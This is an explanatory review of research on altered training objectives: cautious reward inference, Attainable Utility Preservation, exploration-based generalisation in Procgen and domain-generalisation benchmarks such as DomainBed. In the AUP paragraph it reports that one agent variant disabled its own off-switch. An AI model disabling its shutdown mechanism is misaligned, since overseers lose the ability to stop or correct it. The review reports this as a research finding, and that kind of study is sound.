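In the main experiment, the training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grids were 5% lava. The researchers recorded how often the robot entered lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, the cautious version reliably avoided lava, unlike the literal one. Caution also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one registering it as grass and the other as the target.

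In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each cell and no feature for lava. Caution still worked well if Alice fitted her reward directly to the measurements. It worked much less well if she first built a classifier that recognised only grass, dirt and the target, because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target.

The share of runs that enter lava does not fully measure Alice's objective, because a robot that never moved would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method helps if unfamiliar things are usually worse than they look, and the robot cannot learn whether that is true from the written reward. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the robot can measure.

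Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced another form of caution, called Attainable Utility Preservation. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(s, nothing),

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing. Even randomly generated goals work, because an irreversible act such as wedging a crate in a corner affects many goals at once. In five small grid worlds, an agent that planned ahead with this penalty always achieved the best outcome, while an ordinary learner did so in two. A version without a planning model disabled its own off-switch, because it compared only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. The agents trained in the worlds where the researchers tested them, so the experiment concerns unwritten parts of the objective, not unseen settings.

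### Why reward-seekers memorise game levels

In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the designer's reward is correct on every level, but a policy can score well on 200 training levels by recognising each one and repeating what worked there. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with 128 mazes in which the agent could see its position but not the walls or the goal. An agent with memory learned to solve 85% of them, apparently by working out from its movements which maze it was in. On new mazes, it did no better than an untrained policy.

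The researchers then trained agents to explore, without any reward from the game. The exploration reward at step t is

r(s_t) = log(distance from s_t to its second-closest earlier screen),

where s_t is a shrunken image of the current screen and the comparison covers only the current episode. The agent earns more for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen. The entropy bonus used with new partners in Hanabi is different, because it rewards varied actions instead of varied situations.

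After training on 200 levels, the explorers' own score was 1.7% lower on new levels of Maze, 8.5% lower on Jumper and 4.3% lower on Miner. For agents trained on the game's reward, the game score dropped by 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. In another set of runs in the same paper, the Maze explorer's drop was 7.7%. Exploration had the smaller drop in all of the 16 games except Ninja.

Maze suggests that this is because a reward-seeker can memorize a route to the goal for each training maze, and those routes are useless in other mazes. An explorer can do well by following the wall on its right, which works in any maze of this kind. The trained explorers scored over 90% as high as this rule does. Zisselman and colleagues add that the best way to explore a level is the same whatever the reward, so an explorer's policy contains no information about the training rewards. They consider the full explanation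 an open question.

A small gap does not make the explorer good at the game. Reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off the exploration reward, so the Maze explorer learns to avoid the goal. Zisselman and colleagues therefore combine it with reward-seekers in a method called ExpGen:

1. Train ten networks separately on the game's reward, and one network with memory on the exploration reward.
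2. At each step on a new level, check whether enough of the ten networks choose the same action. If they do, take it.
3. If they don't, let the explorer act for a short, random number of steps, then check again.

Disagreement is a sign that the networks are relying on memorised behaviour that does not fit the new level. The explorer then moves the agent somewhere else, where the networks may agree. Varying the number of steps keeps the agent from going back and forth between two positions forever.

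The table gives average scores on new levels over ten runs. PPO is a common policy-gradient method, and IDAAC is a variant designed to generalise. ExpGen can use either to train its ten reward-seeking agents.

| Game | PPO | ExpGen with PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
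| FruitBot | 26.2 | 26.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

In Maze, the test score was 2.7 points higher than with PPO (Δ). Of this gain, 0.5 came from a higher training score (9.6, up from 9.1) and 2.2 from a smaller gap between training and test. The ensemble of ten networks explains little of the gain, because it scored only 6.2 when random actions replaced the explorer. Training PPO for twice as long did not help much either (5.8).

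ExpGen trains separate networks on the two objectives, so it is not quite an example of a single learner trained on an altered reward. The researchers also tried that simpler design in Maze, using a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward. The best version, with an exploration weight of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, beat PPO but scored below ExpGen.

Exploration helps most when the agent has to find its way. It made no difference in FruitBot, and ExpGen scored lower than PPO alone in Plunder and Leaper, though the differences were within the variation between runs. In BigFish, learners struggle mainly because they react to irrelevant colours, and methods that discourage this do much better. All the methods scored poorly in Dodgeball. Zisselman and colleagues also warn against exploring at test time where one wrong action could be disastrous.

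### Extra prediction tasks

IDAAC and another method, PPG, add prediction tasks to the training objective. PPG has separate training phases in which the network that chooses actions also learns to predict future reward. In IDAAC, the same network learns to predict how much better each action is than average, and another term in the objective discourages it from encoding how far the episode has progressed.

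These methods greatly raised test scores in some games, mostly by improving training performance. On StarPilot, PPG scored 22.3 points higher than PPO on new levels (47.2 against 24.9) and 20.6 points higher in training. On BigFish, IDAAC gained 15.6 points on new levels and 12.9 in training. PPO was therefore far from its training maximum, as the short-sighted bird was. Neither method helped in Maze, and on Climber PPG scored 10.2 in training but only 2.8 on new levels, about half of PPO's 5.4.

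### Average error, worst group and invariance

Researchers in image classification have tested altered objectives more systematically. In a typical experiment, they train a network to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. Each style is a domain, and the original objective is to classify images correctly, including those from the domain left out of training.

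Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training examples. Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for image features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

The Colored MNIST dataset illustrates the problem IRM is meant to solve. The task is to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images of handwritten digits. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

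| Classifier uses | 90% domain | 80% domain | Training average | Worst training domain | Hidden 10% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 10 |
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Ordinary training and worst-group training both produce classifiers that rely on colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape even in the training domain where colour is less reliable. IRM should produce one that ignores colour, because the best classifier relies on colour more heavily in one training domain than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Using shape instead of colour lowers training accuracy by 10 points and raises test accuracy by 65 points.

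More varied training data can have a similar effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding another domain with the reversed colour pattern brought accuracy on the worst domain much closer to the typical accuracy, while adding one with the usual pattern did not.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing such methods fairly. It covered nine training methods and seven datasets. For each method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of any penalty. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

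They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations: testing on spare images from the training domains, leaving out each training domain in turn and testing on it, and testing on images from the test domain. The last option is unavailable in practice, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. The table gives average accuracy on hidden domains. The best methods, CORAL and MMD, both penalize differences between domains in the statistics of the network's features.

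| Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | Worst-group | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| A training domain left out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by more than a point under any of the three rules. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM was slightly ahead of ERM on average, but only because of Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2 and ERM scored 58.5. On the other six datasets, IRM's average was 1.8 points below ERM's.

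### How tuning can create a gain

IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. IRM then scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. A network that uses colour classifies 85% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 75% for one that uses shape, so this method selects hyperparameters under which IRM fails to remove colour. Selecting by training-domain accuracy optimises the original objective again, which can undo the alteration.

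A researcher who tunes IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would report scores of 70.2 and 52.0, an 18.2-point gain for IRM. The gain falls to 11.7 points if both methods are tuned on the test domain, and to −0.2 if neither is. The 11.7-point gain shows that IRM's penalty can work, but the designer needs data from the supposedly unseen domain to set it.

Luck can produce a smaller false gain even when no method is better than another. Suppose the test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and reports the best test score will, on average, overstate the method's mean score by about 1.9 points, while a baseline tried once will not be overstated on average. This 1.9-point gain is larger than any average advantage over ERM in DomainBed.

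The same concern applies to ExpGen, whose designers chose the number of votes it requires separately for each game and reported test scores for several tuning experiments. In Maze, however, those scores ranged only from 7.8 to 8.3 across the ensemble sizes and exploration settings they tried, so tuning these settings cannot account for ExpGen's 2.7-point lead over PPO.

A new method can also look better than it is when it is compared with a poorly trained version of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM scored 67.5 on Office-Home, a dataset of household objects, where the best published method had scored 65.5. It also beat the best published results on three other datasets. They credit a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning, and they note that the competing methods might improve with the same changes.

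### Replies to DomainBed

One objection is that DomainBed's networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found that on Office-Home, training only the network's last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training the whole network gave 65.5%. The high score thus came more from the earlier training than from the training domains. With networks that had learned from images without labels, training only the last layer was much less accurate than training the whole network.

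A second comparison of ten methods reduced the information about the test domains available to the networks and to the researchers choosing settings. Several methods changed rank. Fishr dropped from third to eighth with one type of network and from third to sixth with another. IRM and worst-group training scored below ERM on average in both comparisons.

SWAD ranked first every time, 2.0 to 3.3 points ahead of ERM. It averages the network's weights over part of training, which tends to find solutions whose error changes little when the weights shift slightly. SWAD keeps the average-error objective, but the definition used here counts weight averaging as a changed update rule, so DomainBed's negative result does not apply to every kind of alteration.

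Later methods got larger gains by limiting how far a network moves from its earlier training. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared methods for adapting CLIP networks, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. The table gives average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets. The right-hand columns separate images that the original network already matched well with their labels from those it matched poorly.

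| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO (stays close to the original features) | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood (stays close to the original weights and outputs) | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |

Ordinary training (ERM) overwrote useful knowledge and left the network worse than it was before. A penalty for moving away from that knowledge helps for much the same reason as the penalty for departing from human play in Diplomacy. CLIPood beats ERM by 12.6 points on average, while no method in the original DomainBed study beat it by more than 0.9. However, Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning all the methods in the same way, and about half of CLIPood's lead comes from ERM having made the network worse. Even CLIPood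 remained weak on poorly matched images.

### The state of the evidence in 2025 and 2026

ERM may be hard to beat on these datasets because one classifier can be right in every domain. A dog, for example, has the same label in a photograph and a sketch. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, proved that pooling all the domains is enough in such cases, but not when the right answer depends on the domain. Suppose 60% of readers find a sentence offensive and 40% do not. A classifier given only the sentence is wrong for at least 40% of readers, whatever its training objective. If it is also given information about the reader, it can do better while still minimising average error.

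Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 result in which ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training with more tuning, outperformed recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

Newer comparisons suggest that altered objectives may sometimes help. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound, and tuned every method on the training domains alone. They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. This fits the results for sentiment recognition, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not for motor fault diagnosis, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

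No method was best on every task, and one that led on some video tasks came last on motor faults. But MOOSA, the best method on motor faults, had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten of the main comparisons where models were trained on several domains. MOOSA adds prediction tasks to the usual objective, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another and reassembling scrambled inputs. Members of the group that ran these comparisons also designed MOOSA, so results from an independent team would be stronger evidence.

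Results on phone sensor data are closer to the original DomainBed findings. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares ERM with alternative objectives in two test settings. None of the alternatives was significantly better than ERM in either setting, and several were significantly worse in one. ERM++ was the most competitive, but its average lead of 0.8 points over ERM in that setting could be due to chance.
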